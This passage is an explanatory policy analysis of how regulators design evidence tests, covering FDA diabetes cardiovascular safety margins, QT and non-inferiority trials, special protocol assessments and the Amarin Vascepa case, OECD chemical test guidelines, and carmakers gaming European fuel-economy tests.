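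FDA didn't treat the first margin, 1.8, as sufficient by itself. It said an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The whole interval would then lie above 1, so the trial would have met the margin while finding statistically significant harm. A drug can also fail a margin when the harm isn't statistically significant. In one illustration from FDA's slides, the estimate is 1.14 and the interval runs from 0.98 to 1.33, which includes 1 but exceeds the 1.3 margin.

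FDA also asked companies to include patients at higher cardiovascular risk and expected trials to last at least two years. An independent committee had to classify each possible heart attack, stroke or death without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

FDA expected companies to start by pooling their ordinary trials, and to add a dedicated safety trial only if the pooled data weren't enough. But Regier and colleagues found that every new type of diabetes drug approved after 2008 had a dedicated trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people. Saxagliptin's trial enrolled 16,492 people and recorded 1,222 events, about 30 times as many as the original programme.

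By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule, and none had found an increase in major cardiovascular events. Some drugs reduced these events, including empagliflozin (by 14%) and liraglutide (by 13%). Empagliflozin also reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%.

The trials also found that more patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations. The main measure counted neither harm, so a drug could meet both margins and still have a serious side effect.

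Eight drugs are too few to show that the rule was unnecessary, even though all of them passed. By the exact zero-event bound, eight clean results are compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful. The drugs also came from only three classes, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated drugs would. And companies may have abandoned some riskier candidates because they expected them to fail.

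### Positive controls and the thorough QT study

Reversing the burden of proof stops applicants from gaining by running small trials, but they can still gain by running careless ones. If patients skip doses or staff take measurements at the wrong time, a harmful product looks more like a harmless one, however large the trial is.

Drug regulators dealt with this problem in E14, a 2005 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for medicines. E14 concerns drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the part of a heartbeat when the heart's main chambers contract and recover. A long QT interval can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

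In a thorough QT study, usually in healthy volunteers, the company compares its drug with placebo at several times after a dose. It has to show that the largest average increase has a one-sided 95% upper bound below 10 milliseconds. For a single time point and separate groups, the size of the study follows from

volunteers per group = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.64 + 1.28)² ÷ (margin − true effect)²

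If the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds and the drug adds 3, the company needs about 35 volunteers per group for a 90% chance of passing. If the drug adds 5, the company needs about 69 per group.

Suppose the company measures too long after each dose, which halves every measured effect. With 35 volunteers per group, a drug that adds 12 milliseconds would then pass about half the time, instead of less than 1% of the time.

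E14 therefore calls for a positive control, a drug known to lengthen the QT interval. Companies usually use the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the study doesn't detect moxifloxacin's effect, then finding no effect from the new drug isn't reassuring.

A positive control is useful only if its effect is about as small as the effect that worries the regulator. A drug that added 50 milliseconds would stand out even in a study that halved every effect. E14 asks for a control with an effect of about 5 milliseconds, the level of regulatory concern. The company also has to measure both drugs with the same care, which is easier to ensure if the people reading the heart traces don't know which drug was given.

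If a drug fails the study, the company has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, but the drug isn't automatically refused. A short study in volunteers can show where more expensive safety work is needed because the QT interval gives an early warning of the rhythm disturbance. HbA1c doesn't give early warning of heart attacks, so diabetes companies had to wait for heart attacks to occur.

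### Non-inferiority trials

When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. The company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with the existing one. The harm to rule out is a loss of benefit, so the trial has to show that the new drug is less effective by no more than a set margin.

Suppose 80% of patients with a bacterial infection recover on an existing antibiotic and 60% recover without an effective one. To pass, a new drug's trial must rule out a recovery rate more than 10 percentage points below the existing antibiotic's, a margin equal to half of that antibiotic's benefit. With 340 patients per group, an equally good drug has a 90% chance of passing and a useless drug has almost none.

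But if the company's doctors diagnose carelessly, many patients may have a virus, which antibiotics don't affect. Suppose three-quarters do, and 80% of them recover whatever they take. The difference between the existing antibiotic and a useless drug shrinks from 20 points to 5, and the useless drug passes about 35% of the time. In a placebo-controlled trial, the same carelessness would hurt the company by hiding the benefit of an effective drug.

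In its 2026 draft on substantial evidence, FDA points out that a successful non-inferiority trial could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. To rule out the second possibility, the trial needs what ICH's E10 guideline (2000) calls assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Including the existing drug doesn't establish this by itself, because a two-group trial doesn't show whether that drug worked this time. If the company can ethically add a placebo group, the existing drug becomes a positive control.

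Otherwise the regulator has to rely on earlier trials. FDA considers the design credible when the existing drug had a large and consistent effect in similar patients and settings. The margin must also be smaller than that effect, or a drug no better than placebo could meet it.

Even a sensible margin can fail if each company compares its drug with the last one approved. In the antibiotic example, a new drug with a true recovery rate of 71%, 9 points below the established drug, could pass legitimately. If the next company compares its drug with that one and is another 9 points worse, its drug will have a recovery rate of 62%, barely above no treatment. The regulator can prevent this by requiring every company to compare its drug with the best established one.

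### Choosing the margin and the power

The margin should depend on how much harm the product's benefits can justify. Suppose a diabetes drug would prevent 600 serious complications a year in every 100,000 patients, and that each is about as bad as a heart attack. The drug does more good than harm only if it causes fewer than 600 extra heart attacks. The break-even risk ratio is therefore 1.2 if 3% of patients would have a heart attack anyway, and 1.6 if only 1% would.

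A single ratio for all patients therefore allows very different amounts of harm. At a risk ratio of 1.3, the drug would cause 900 extra heart attacks a year per 100,000 patients in the first group and 300 in the second. A regulator also shouldn't loosen the margin just to make the trial affordable, since the trial might then succeed without showing that the product is worth having.

If the regulator keeps the original burden of proof, it has to choose a minimum power. The next table gives the lowest power at which a clean result makes a product likely enough to be harmless that the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting it. These figures are for the case where approving a harmless product is worth 1 and harmless products cause a false alarm 2.5% of the time.

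| Loss from approving a hazardous product | 10% of products are hazardous | 30% of products are hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No test needed | 24% |
| 19 | 54% | 88% |
| 99 | 91% | 98% |

These are minimums, and higher power may still be worthwhile. Raising power from 80% to 90% takes about 34% more patients. If 30% of products are hazardous and approving one causes a loss of 19, the extra power prevents a total loss of 570 per 1,000 applications. The conventional 80% has no special justification when a missed hazard could be catastrophic.

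### Meeting a power rule on paper

A trial's power depends on assumptions the applicant makes beforehand, and an applicant that benefits from a weak test has a reason to choose optimistic ones.

An applicant can meet a minimum power requirement by assuming a large hazard. A trial with 88 events has 90% power to detect a doubling of risk but only 23% power to detect a 30% increase. The applicant can also overestimate how often events will happen. If events are half as frequent as planned, a trial of fixed length will record only 44, and its power to detect a 30% increase falls to 14%. The applicant could still truthfully state in the protocol that the planned trial had 90% power to detect a doubling.

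The regulator can remove the first opportunity by setting the size of the hazard, and the second with an event-driven trial, which continues until it has recorded a fixed number of events. If events are rarer than expected, the trial takes longer but keeps its power.

An event count can still mislead if it includes events that the product couldn't have caused. Suppose a drug raises the risk of heart attack by 80%, but half of the events counted in the placebo group are harmless chest pains that the drug doesn't affect. The overall risk ratio is then 1.4. With 122 events, the drug has a 28% chance of meeting the 1.8 margin, compared with 2.5% if every event were a real heart attack. This is a good reason for FDA's requirement that an independent committee classify the events.

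Reversing the burden of proof makes most planning assumptions harmless. The confidence interval is calculated from the events that occurred, so an applicant that expected more events than that will have a wide interval and probably fail. The regulator still has to check how the applicant defined and measured the events.

### The cost of ruling out harm, and staged margins

The main objection to rule-out trials is that they are slow and expensive. By mid-2016, six of the diabetes trials had enrolled almost 50,000 people. A patient advocate writing in diaTribe's *A Complicated Case of the Heart* put the combined cost of two trials at $300 million. Regier and colleagues report that at least one large company, Bristol-Myers Squibb, left the field, and that others cut their investment because of the high costs.

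Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association said that the trials had taught doctors little about cardiovascular disease. Robert Eckel of the University of Colorado argued that ordinary trials would probably reveal any meaningful safety problem. His argument is hard to reconcile with the small size of the programmes that came before the rule, because with 40 events, even an 80% increase in risk would go undetected more than half the time.

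The two margins were a way to limit the delay. Ruling out a ratio of 1.3 takes five times as many patient-years as ruling out 1.8. With 10,000 patients and a yearly event rate of 3%, a company would record the 122 events needed to rule out 1.8 in about five months and the 611 needed to rule out 1.3 in about two years. It could also use early data from a long trial to meet the 1.8 margin. For canagliflozin, 161 of the 201 events that FDA considered before approval came from a trial that was still running.

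Even a smaller trial can find a benefit. The company developing another drug, semaglutide, designed a trial of 3,297 patients to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval, and the trial found a significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

Staging lets some harmful drugs reach patients before the second trial is finished. With 122 events, a drug with a true risk ratio of 1.3 has a 44% chance of meeting the 1.8 margin, and one with a ratio of 1.5 has a 17% chance. If 100,000 patients with a 3% yearly risk take the drug with the 1.3 ratio, it will cause about 900 extra events each year until the company finishes the second trial and FDA withdraws the drug.

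Some experts would have preferred a single, stricter test. David Nathan of Harvard and Michael Farkouh of the University of Toronto called the staged approach a "problematic compromise" and thought companies should ideally complete the full trial before approval. A group of academics, companies and regulators that met in 2018 recommended requiring only the 1.3 margin for approval, according to SPS's *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies*.

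In October 2018, FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring applicants to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, but members on both sides wanted changes, according to AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes*. Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that members urged FDA to replace the two steps with longer and broader trials before approval.

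FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft guidance, withdrew the 2008 rule because none of the trials had found an increased risk of events such as heart attacks. In place of the margins, it calls for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in final-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two. At least 600 patients must have cardiovascular disease. Companies objected that the total was unnecessarily large, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*.

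The new rule ensures that companies study sicker patients for longer than they did before 2008. But a minimum number of patient-years doesn't reverse the burden of proof. If 1% of patients have an event each year and the control group is the same size, a trial with 4,000 patient-years on the drug will have about 80 events across both groups, which gives it a 22% chance of detecting a 30% increase in risk. FDA can still ask a company to rule out a margin when it has a specific concern, but a trial with few events is less likely to raise one.

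## Agreeing the protocol before the test starts

A company about to enrol thousands of patients wants to know that the regulator will still accept its endpoint and analysis when the results arrive. In the United States it can ask for a special protocol assessment (SPA), in which FDA reviews the plan for a study and may agree in writing to its design and size. Congress created the procedure in 1997. Companies had complained that FDA could change its requirements long after a trial had begun, because of new staff or new thinking, according to *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* (Valentine and Varond, 2016).

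### How a special protocol assessment works

FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a guidance for companies, describes the current procedure. A clinical trial in any phase of development is eligible if it is meant to be the main evidence that a drug works and the company has not started screening patients. FDA also accepts some animal studies, tests of how well a drug keeps, and studies of biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs.

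The company normally meets with FDA first to explain how the trial fits into its plans. It then submits a single complete protocol, with a statistical plan, background evidence and specific questions. It must justify the dose, the endpoint, the control group, the precautions against bias and missing data and, for a non-inferiority trial, the margin.

FDA aims to finish 90% of reviews within 45 days, though it can take longer if it consults outside experts. If the company sends unrequested changes during the review, FDA treats the request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day review of the revised protocol.

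FDA then sends a letter that either records an agreement or explains why there isn't one. After a refusal, the company can revise the protocol and resubmit it, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway. FDA can still approve a drug without an agreement, because it judges the application on the data.

An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, such as who can enrol, the dose, the endpoints, the size of the trial and the planned analysis. It doesn't cover minor details or settle whether one trial will be enough. It also doesn't guarantee approval, even if the trial follows the protocol and succeeds. In *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States FDA*, a federal court opinion, Engelmayer (2015) wrote that FDA must approve a drug that meets the agreed benchmarks. But that remark was background in a dispute about advertising, and it goes further than the statute, which only restricts changes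 to the agreement.

Once the trial has begun, FDA and the company can change the agreement if both consent in writing. If the company changes the endpoint or the patient population by itself, the agreement no longer binds FDA.

FDA can also rescind an agreement without the company's consent. To do so, the director of the reviewing division must find that a "substantial scientific issue" crucial to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has come to light since the trial began. FDA gives four examples: data that cast doubt on the agreed endpoint, a new safety concern, a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing information in the company's request. FDA must offer the company a meeting, and the company can appeal within the agency.

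Valentine and Varond, commenting on a 2016 draft that contained the first three examples, objected that the examples seemed to give FDA almost unlimited discretion. FDA kept all three in the final version.

FDA's main drug centre rescinded fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it signed between 1997 and 2016. But this figure understates the risk to a company with a successful trial, because the total includes animal studies and failed trials, where the company had little use for the agreement by the end. For example, if 200 of 1,000 agreements covered successful trials, and nine of those 200 were rescinded and none of the others were, the rescission rate would be 4.5% for successful trials and 0.9% overall.

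### Amarin and the ANCHOR trial

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In 2012 the FDA approved it for patients with very high levels, above 500 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors treat such patients mainly to prevent inflammation of the pancreas, as Rosebraugh, an FDA official, explained in a later court case.

Amarin also wanted to sell Vascepa to a much larger group, people who already took statins but still had triglyceride levels between 200 and 499. Treatment for this group was meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes. In July 2009 the FDA agreed to the design of the ANCHOR trial, whose main endpoint was the change in triglycerides over 12 weeks.

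FDA wanted more evidence than this surrogate, so it also required Amarin to start REDUCE-IT, a much longer trial that would count heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. FDA would not accept an application based on ANCHOR until REDUCE-IT had enrolled half its patients. Amarin said this condition cost more than $100 million and delayed its application by over 16 months.

ANCHOR succeeded. Triglycerides fell by 21.5% compared with placebo, and Amarin applied for the wider approval in February 2013.

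By then, three trials of other drugs had cast doubt on the endpoint. ACCORD-Lipid tested fenofibrate, and AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE tested niacin. Both drugs also lowered triglycerides, but adding them to statins didn't reduce cardiovascular events. In October 2013 an FDA advisory panel voted 9 to 2 to wait for REDUCE-IT, which had enrolled more than 6,000 of a planned 8,000 patients, as NEJM (2013) reported.

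FDA rescinded the agreement less than two weeks later. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reports that Amarin's shares fell 15% in early after-hours trading. They fell another 24% in January 2014 when FDA declined to reinstate the agreement, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). Amarin lost appeals at three levels of the agency, and FDA refused the application in April 2015.

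Amarin argued that fenofibrates and niacin work differently from Vascepa, and that the three trials weren't designed to test the benefit of lowering triglycerides in patients whose levels stayed high on statins. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that Vascepa might still work. FDA had agreed to the endpoint on the assumption that lower triglycerides would mean fewer heart attacks, and there was now much less reason to believe this. FDA also withdrew its approval of fenofibrate and niacin products for the same kind of patient, but not until 18 months after it rescinded Amarin's agreement.

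REDUCE-IT reported its results in 2018. Over about five years, 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo. FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk in 2019.

The refusal therefore delayed the approval of a drug that probably works, though doctors could already prescribe it off-label. Amarin said that more than half of Vascepa prescriptions in the year to March 2014 were for the unapproved use. But FDA was right to doubt the surrogate endpoint. When the drug later succeeded in REDUCE-IT, patients benefited about equally whatever triglyceride level they reached, which suggests that it works mainly in some other way. Some researchers suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo did slight harm and made Vascepa look better than it was.

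### What an agreement is worth to the applicant

The value of an agreement depends on how likely the regulator is to abandon it. The applicant for whom approval is worth 100 and the test costs 40 has a 40% chance of approval at a cutoff of 0.75, so it just covers its costs. If the regulator sometimes refuses, for reasons unrelated to quality, a product that met the cutoff, the applicant's chance falls below 40%. This could happen when a new reviewer prefers a different endpoint. The regulator then has to lower the cutoff to keep the applicant willing to test.

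| Passing products that the regulator refuses | Highest cutoff at which the applicant tests | Regulator's net gain per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 194 |
| 10% | 0.675 | 140 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 80 |
| One-third | 0.5 | 0 |

A refusal rate of 1% does little damage, but companies respond to the rate they expect, and a prominent case like Amarin's may make them expect a higher one.

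Rescinding agreements because of new evidence also prevents some wrong approvals. Suppose 300 good products and 100 bad ones pass at the cutoff of 0.75, and later evidence casts doubt on 10 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. The regulator gains 200 if it honours every agreement, and 220 if it rescinds the agreements for those 40 products and applicants still run their tests.

But the applicant in this example wouldn't run its test, because its chance of approval would fall from 40% to 36%. To get the applicant to test, the regulator would have to lower the cutoff to about 0.66, and would then gain only 180. The right to rescind is therefore most useful for products that are very profitable compared with the cost of testing them. For products that are barely worth testing, the regulator may do better to honour an outdated agreement.

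The regulator can also write the agreement so that it ends only under stated conditions. ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE were all under way when FDA signed the ANCHOR agreement in 2009. FDA could have said then that lowering triglycerides would no longer be enough for approval if those trials found no reduction in cardiovascular events. Amarin would still have faced that risk, but could have considered it before paying for ANCHOR. Stated conditions can't cover surprises, so FDA would still need some power to rescind the agreement.

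### Why the plan has to come before the data

An agreed protocol also protects the regulator, because the company can't choose its analysis after seeing the results. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models this problem. A pre-analysis plan sets out how the researcher will analyse the data, and is written before anyone sees them. In the model, a company can leave out results but can't falsify them, and the regulator doesn't know which results the company has.

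In their example, a company may have results from two trial sites. The regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the first site produced a result and a 50% chance that the second did. It wants a useless drug to pass no more than 5% of the time. The table compares four rules, for a useless drug and for an effective one with an average z-score of 2 at each site.

| Rule | Useless drug passes | Effective drug passes |
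|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the company reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Count only the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the company name its sites in advance, and require results from all of them | 4.8% | 72% |

Under the first rule, a company with both results can report either one or the two combined, whichever looks best, so a useless drug from such a company passes 11% of the time. The average in the table is lower because some companies have only one result or none. With ten sites, Kasy and Spiess find that a useless drug would pass almost half the time.

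The next two rules prevent this but waste information. Requiring results from both sites fails every company that could run only one, and counting only the first site ignores any result from the second. A plan made in advance lets the regulator use what the company knows about its own sites. The company gains nothing by naming the wrong sites, because it hasn't seen the results yet.

Kasy and Spiess prove that the regulator can achieve the best possible test in two steps. It first lets the company choose in advance any test that keeps the error rate within the limit, and then assumes the worst about any result the company leaves out. The second step would have helped in the earlier trial, where a useless drug looked effective because 50 patients dropped out. If the regulator counts those patients as not having recovered, the recovery rate is 40% in both groups.

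In this model, the plan is useful only because the company and the regulator want different things. If they wanted the same decisions, the company could analyse the data first and then recommend the best decision.

A complete plan must specify what follows from every possible result. The aducanumab protocol allowed two interpretations of a failure at the low dose. Working through possible results in advance, for example by running the planned analysis on invented data, would reveal many of these gaps.

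Complete plans can be complicated, but simpler ones may work nearly as well. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with data from an experiment on ways to motivate workers. When the researcher knew which results would be available, replacing the best plan with a standard statistical test reduced expected power only from 52% to 50%. When the researcher wasn't sure, expected power fell from 32% to 26%.

The model leaves out the cost of writing a plan and the possibility that a reviewer will ask for more data. FDA can ask for records of individual patients, so drug companies can't hide results as easily as the company in the model. But companies and FDA reviewers can still analyse the same records in many ways, so an agreed plan also protects the company from a reviewer who looks for an analysis in which the drug fails.

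### Evidence from European scientific advice

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) offers companies scientific advice on their trial plans. Unlike an SPA agreement, this advice doesn't bind the agency.

Collignon, Koenig and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, followed up 59 trials on which the EMA had given advice between 2007 and 2012. Each had an adaptive design, which lets the company change the trial partway through, for instance by dropping a dose or enrolling more patients. The EMA accepted 15 of the designs outright, accepted 32 subject to changes and rejected 12.

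The researchers, several of whom worked for regulators, could trace only 31 of the trials. The next table shows whether public sources still described those trials as adaptive.

| EMA's advice on the adaptive design | Trials traced | Still described as adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7 | 6 |
| Accepted subject to changes | 17 | 7 |
| Not accepted | 7 | 5 |

Many companies seem to have simplified their plans when the EMA had reservations. But five of the seven whose designs it rejected apparently went ahead with an adaptive trial. The numbers are small, and the researchers counted six trials as adaptive only because the company had asked for advice after the trial started.

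Of the 31 trials, 23 had ended, 9 had found a significant effect on the main endpoint and 4 had supported an approval. Collignon and colleagues strongly recommend that companies seek advice early and follow it. That is sensible, but four approvals are far too few to show how much following the advice helps.

Regnstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications for pharmaceutical drugs submitted to the European Medicines Agency*, found no clear link between asking for advice and winning approval, but companies that followed the advice were much more likely to win approval than those that didn't. Larger companies also did better.

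This doesn't prove that following the advice caused the success, because well-run companies may be more likely both to follow advice and to develop good drugs. Suppose the advice has no effect, and half of companies are well run and succeed 80% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If 90% of the well-run companies follow the advice and 30% of the others do, the success rate is still 70% among those that follow it and 45% among the rest.

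Adjusting for a company's size removes only part of this problem, since small companies can be well run too. Comparing products from the same company, some developed according to the advice and some not, would be more informative. Even then, a company might ignore the advice mainly when its drug was weak or it couldn't afford the recommended trial.

### When the adviser is also the judge

Approval is also a biased measure of whether the advice was good. An agency that recommends an endpoint is likely to accept that endpoint later, so companies that follow its advice may win approval more often even if their trials are no better at separating good drugs from bad ones. Researchers could avoid this bias by checking how the approved drugs perform in later trials.

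The same overlap can affect individual decisions. A reviewer who helped design a trial may be slow to notice its flaws, or reluctant to refuse a product after telling the company the design was sound. Frequent meetings, like those between the FDA and Biogen over aducanumab, can add to this pressure.

Amarin's case shows that an agency can reject its own earlier advice, but the process lacked an independent decision-maker. FDA decided whether to keep its agreement with Amarin, and more senior FDA officials heard the appeals. The advisory panel gave an outside opinion on the science but did not decide whether the new evidence was strong enough to end the agreement.

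Giving the two jobs to separate teams would reduce the reviewers' attachment to their own advice. But if the second team could ignore what the first had agreed, the agreement would no longer protect companies. The second team could instead accept the agreed design and judge only how well the company ran the trial and the results. If it thought the design had become outdated, it could refer that question to an outside panel.

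## Choosing between a standard test and a tailored one

An agreed protocol covers one study of one product. A regulator can instead write a single procedure and make every applicant follow it, as Europe does for the fuel consumption of cars. Reviewers then mainly check that the applicant followed the procedure, and they can compare products directly. A standard test also takes away the choice of design that gave the applicant an advantage in the running example.

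Suppose a standard test passes 90% of good products and 5% of bad ones. With a prior of 0.3, the regulator gains 270 per 1,000 applications from good products and loses 35 on bad ones. Its net gain is 235, compared with 200 when applicants design their own tests to meet a cutoff of 0.75. With the standard test, the regulator also doesn't have to promise to refuse products it would rather approve.

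The drawback is that applicants know the procedure in advance and can build bad products to pass it.

| Bad products built to pass | All bad products that pass | Posterior after a pass | Regulator's net gain if it approves every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.89 | 235 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.80 | 202 |
| 20% | 24% | 0.62 | 102 |
| 40% | 43% | 0.47 | −31 |

A regulator that still relied on the original pass rates would calculate a posterior of 0.89 in every row. The same error can occur without cheating if a new kind of product has a fault that the procedure doesn't measure. A tailored test can check for that fault if someone anticipates it.

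### OECD Test Guidelines for chemicals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes procedures, called Test Guidelines, for testing whether chemicals are harmful. There are about 150, according to Concawe, a research body of the European oil refining industry. Under a 1981 decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data, a member country must accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed a Test Guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical.

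Before a method becomes a Test Guideline, its developers have to validate it. Harrill (2025), in *International harmonization of test method validation*, a presentation by a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets out the usual steps:

1. The developer fixes the procedure and shows that its results are relevant to the harm in question.
2. The developer's laboratory repeats the test to see whether it gets the same results.
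3. Other laboratories, sometimes only two or three in all, run the same procedure. The organisers often code the samples so that staff don't know which chemical they are testing.
4. Independent reviewers examine the results before the OECD adopts the method.

Laboratories can validate a standard test by trying it on chemicals whose effects are already known, which lets the regulator estimate how often harmful and harmless products pass. Even so, a test that correctly flags all of 30 known harmful chemicals could still miss about 10% of harmful chemicals in general. A tailored test has not been checked this way, and a positive control only partly makes up for that.

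Harrill puts the average cost of a validation study at $300,000 to $500,000, but a failed study can cost far more. Organisers stopped one study of a cell test for chemicals that act like oestrogen after spending over $4 million, because laboratories couldn't reproduce each other's results. The cause was a fairly minor difference in procedure, which would probably have gone unnoticed if a single applicant had run the test once for its own product.

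Projects typically stay on the OECD's workplan for one to three years, according to ICAPO (2026), a coalition of animal-protection groups, but much of the work can happen before a project joins the workplan. For one guideline on nanoparticles, an OECD workplan (2024) shows the organisers sending out test materials in 2021 and aiming for approval in April 2025. The OECD's guidance on validation is also slow to change. It dates from 2005, and ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026) describes a revision still under way.

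Once a guideline exists, each study that follows it can save a lot of money. For example, a study that measures the effects of repeated doses costs about €316,000. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that a new industrial chemical is sold in three regions and that, without the agreement to accept each other's data, each additional region would reject 30% of the data. One accepted study therefore saves an average of 2 × 0.3 × €316,000, or about €190,000. For a new pesticide, whose full set of tests costs €21.5 million, the same method gives a saving of €18.8 million.

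The OECD puts the total saving at about €309 million a year, after subtracting €8 million for running the programme. The rejection rates come from a survey of companies, so the exact figure is uncertain. If other regions rejected 10% of pesticide data instead of 35%, the annual saving on pesticides would fall from €207 million to €59 million. The €8 million also excludes laboratory validation work. But even a $500,000 study for each of the 56 guideline updates that ICAPO (2025) counted in June 2025 would have added only $28 million. The agreement almost certainly pays for itself, though these savings don't show how well the tests detect harmful chemicals.

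### The European driving cycle

Europe's old test for cars, the New European Driving Cycle, was a fixed series of speeds and accelerations that a professional driver followed with the car on rollers. Testers measured the tailpipe emissions and used them to calculate fuel consumption. For about a decade, the resulting rating mattered mostly for labels and advertising. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) rating of each maker's new cars, and many countries began to tax cars by the same rating.

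Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel economy ratings with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars. At the start of their data, cars released around 1998 used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test. By 2014 the gap was almost 55%, and it had grown at every large maker. The rise was about 41 percentage points after controlling for the model and the driver's mileage, or 34 after also controlling for the car's age. They conclude that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy since the policy began was false.

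Company-car drivers may use more fuel than other drivers, but wider data show the same trend. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, used data from 1.3 million vehicles in eight countries and found that the gap rose from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017.

Makers could improve the rating without improving the car. According to media and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee cite, makers removed mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the exact speeds of the test cycle. American rules are much more explicit about the test vehicle, which may help explain why ICCT (2017) found that the gap had grown more slowly in the United States than in the EU.

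In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of going further by installing a defeat device, software that recognised the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Tighter rules on tyres or mirrors wouldn't have exposed it, because the cars really were clean in the laboratory. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

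### Who gains when makers game the test

Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers can benefit when makers falsify fuel ratings. They simulate a rule that requires a 5% cut in average rated fuel consumption. If makers comply honestly by selling more of their efficient models, many buyers pay more or get cars they like less. If makers fake the whole cut, buyers are €215 per household better off than under honest compliance, even if they believe the ratings. They lose €17 by choosing cars that burn more fuel than they expect, but gain €232 from lower prices.

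The faking that produces this gain also harms everyone affected by pollution because, compared with honest compliance, cars use 6.3% more fuel on average and makers sell 4.6% more of them. The gain also depends on honest compliance being expensive. If makers could save fuel for less than the savings are worth to buyers, faking would leave buyers €375 worse off.

A regulator therefore can't count on customers to expose a weak test when the harm falls on other people. It can't count on honest competitors to set the norm either, because the rule roughly triples a maker's gain from gaming the test when its rivals are honest.

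### Europe's move to on-road tests

From September 2017, Europe phased in a more realistic laboratory cycle and a separate road test for new models. In the road test, portable equipment measures nitrogen oxides and particles while the car drives in ordinary traffic. Speed, temperature and altitude can vary within published limits, so the maker knows the range of conditions but can't tune the car to one sequence.

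CO2 ratings still come from laboratory tests, but since 2021 new cars have had to carry a meter that records their fuel consumption on the road. National authorities must also check the ratings by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission.

The new cycle is a clear improvement. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses drivers' reports to estimate a gap of about 37% for cars registered in 2016 and 11% to 12% for those registered in 2021 to 2023. The on-board meters, which cover about 8 million cars, show a larger gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023.

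A standard test can fail for a new kind of product, as it did for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or an engine. Their official emissions value depends on an assumed share of electric driving, but owners use the engine far more than assumed. Díaz and colleagues find that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value.

Europe corrected the formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. But a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later ones, according to newmobility.news' *PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). So a regulator may find it as hard to keep updating a standard as to keep to a cutoff. Díaz and colleagues recommend tightening a maker's future CO2 target to offset any growth in its gap. A maker that improved its rating only on paper would then have to make up the difference later.

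### Tailored protocols and mixed forms

Drug trials are at the other extreme. No single procedure could test both an antibiotic and a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, so each company writes a protocol with patients, doses and endpoints that suit its drug. Reviewers then have to judge every choice, and they can't easily compare one drug's results with another's.

Copies of existing drugs are more alike, so the FDA can standardise more of the test. In the usual study of a generic drug, volunteers take both the copy and the original, and the company compares how much of each reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original has to lie between 80% and 125%, which sets a rule-out margin in each direction. A copy with an interval from 88% to 103% passes, but an interval from 78% to 92% fails.

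This method doesn't suit every drug. For an inhaler, the amount of drug in the blood is a poor measure of how much reached the right part of the lungs. The FDA therefore publishes product-specific guidance, which recommends studies for testing copies of a particular drug. A company can propose a different method if it justifies the choice. Because the FDA usually writes the guidance for all copies of a drug, a single applicant has less opportunity to shape the test around its own product.

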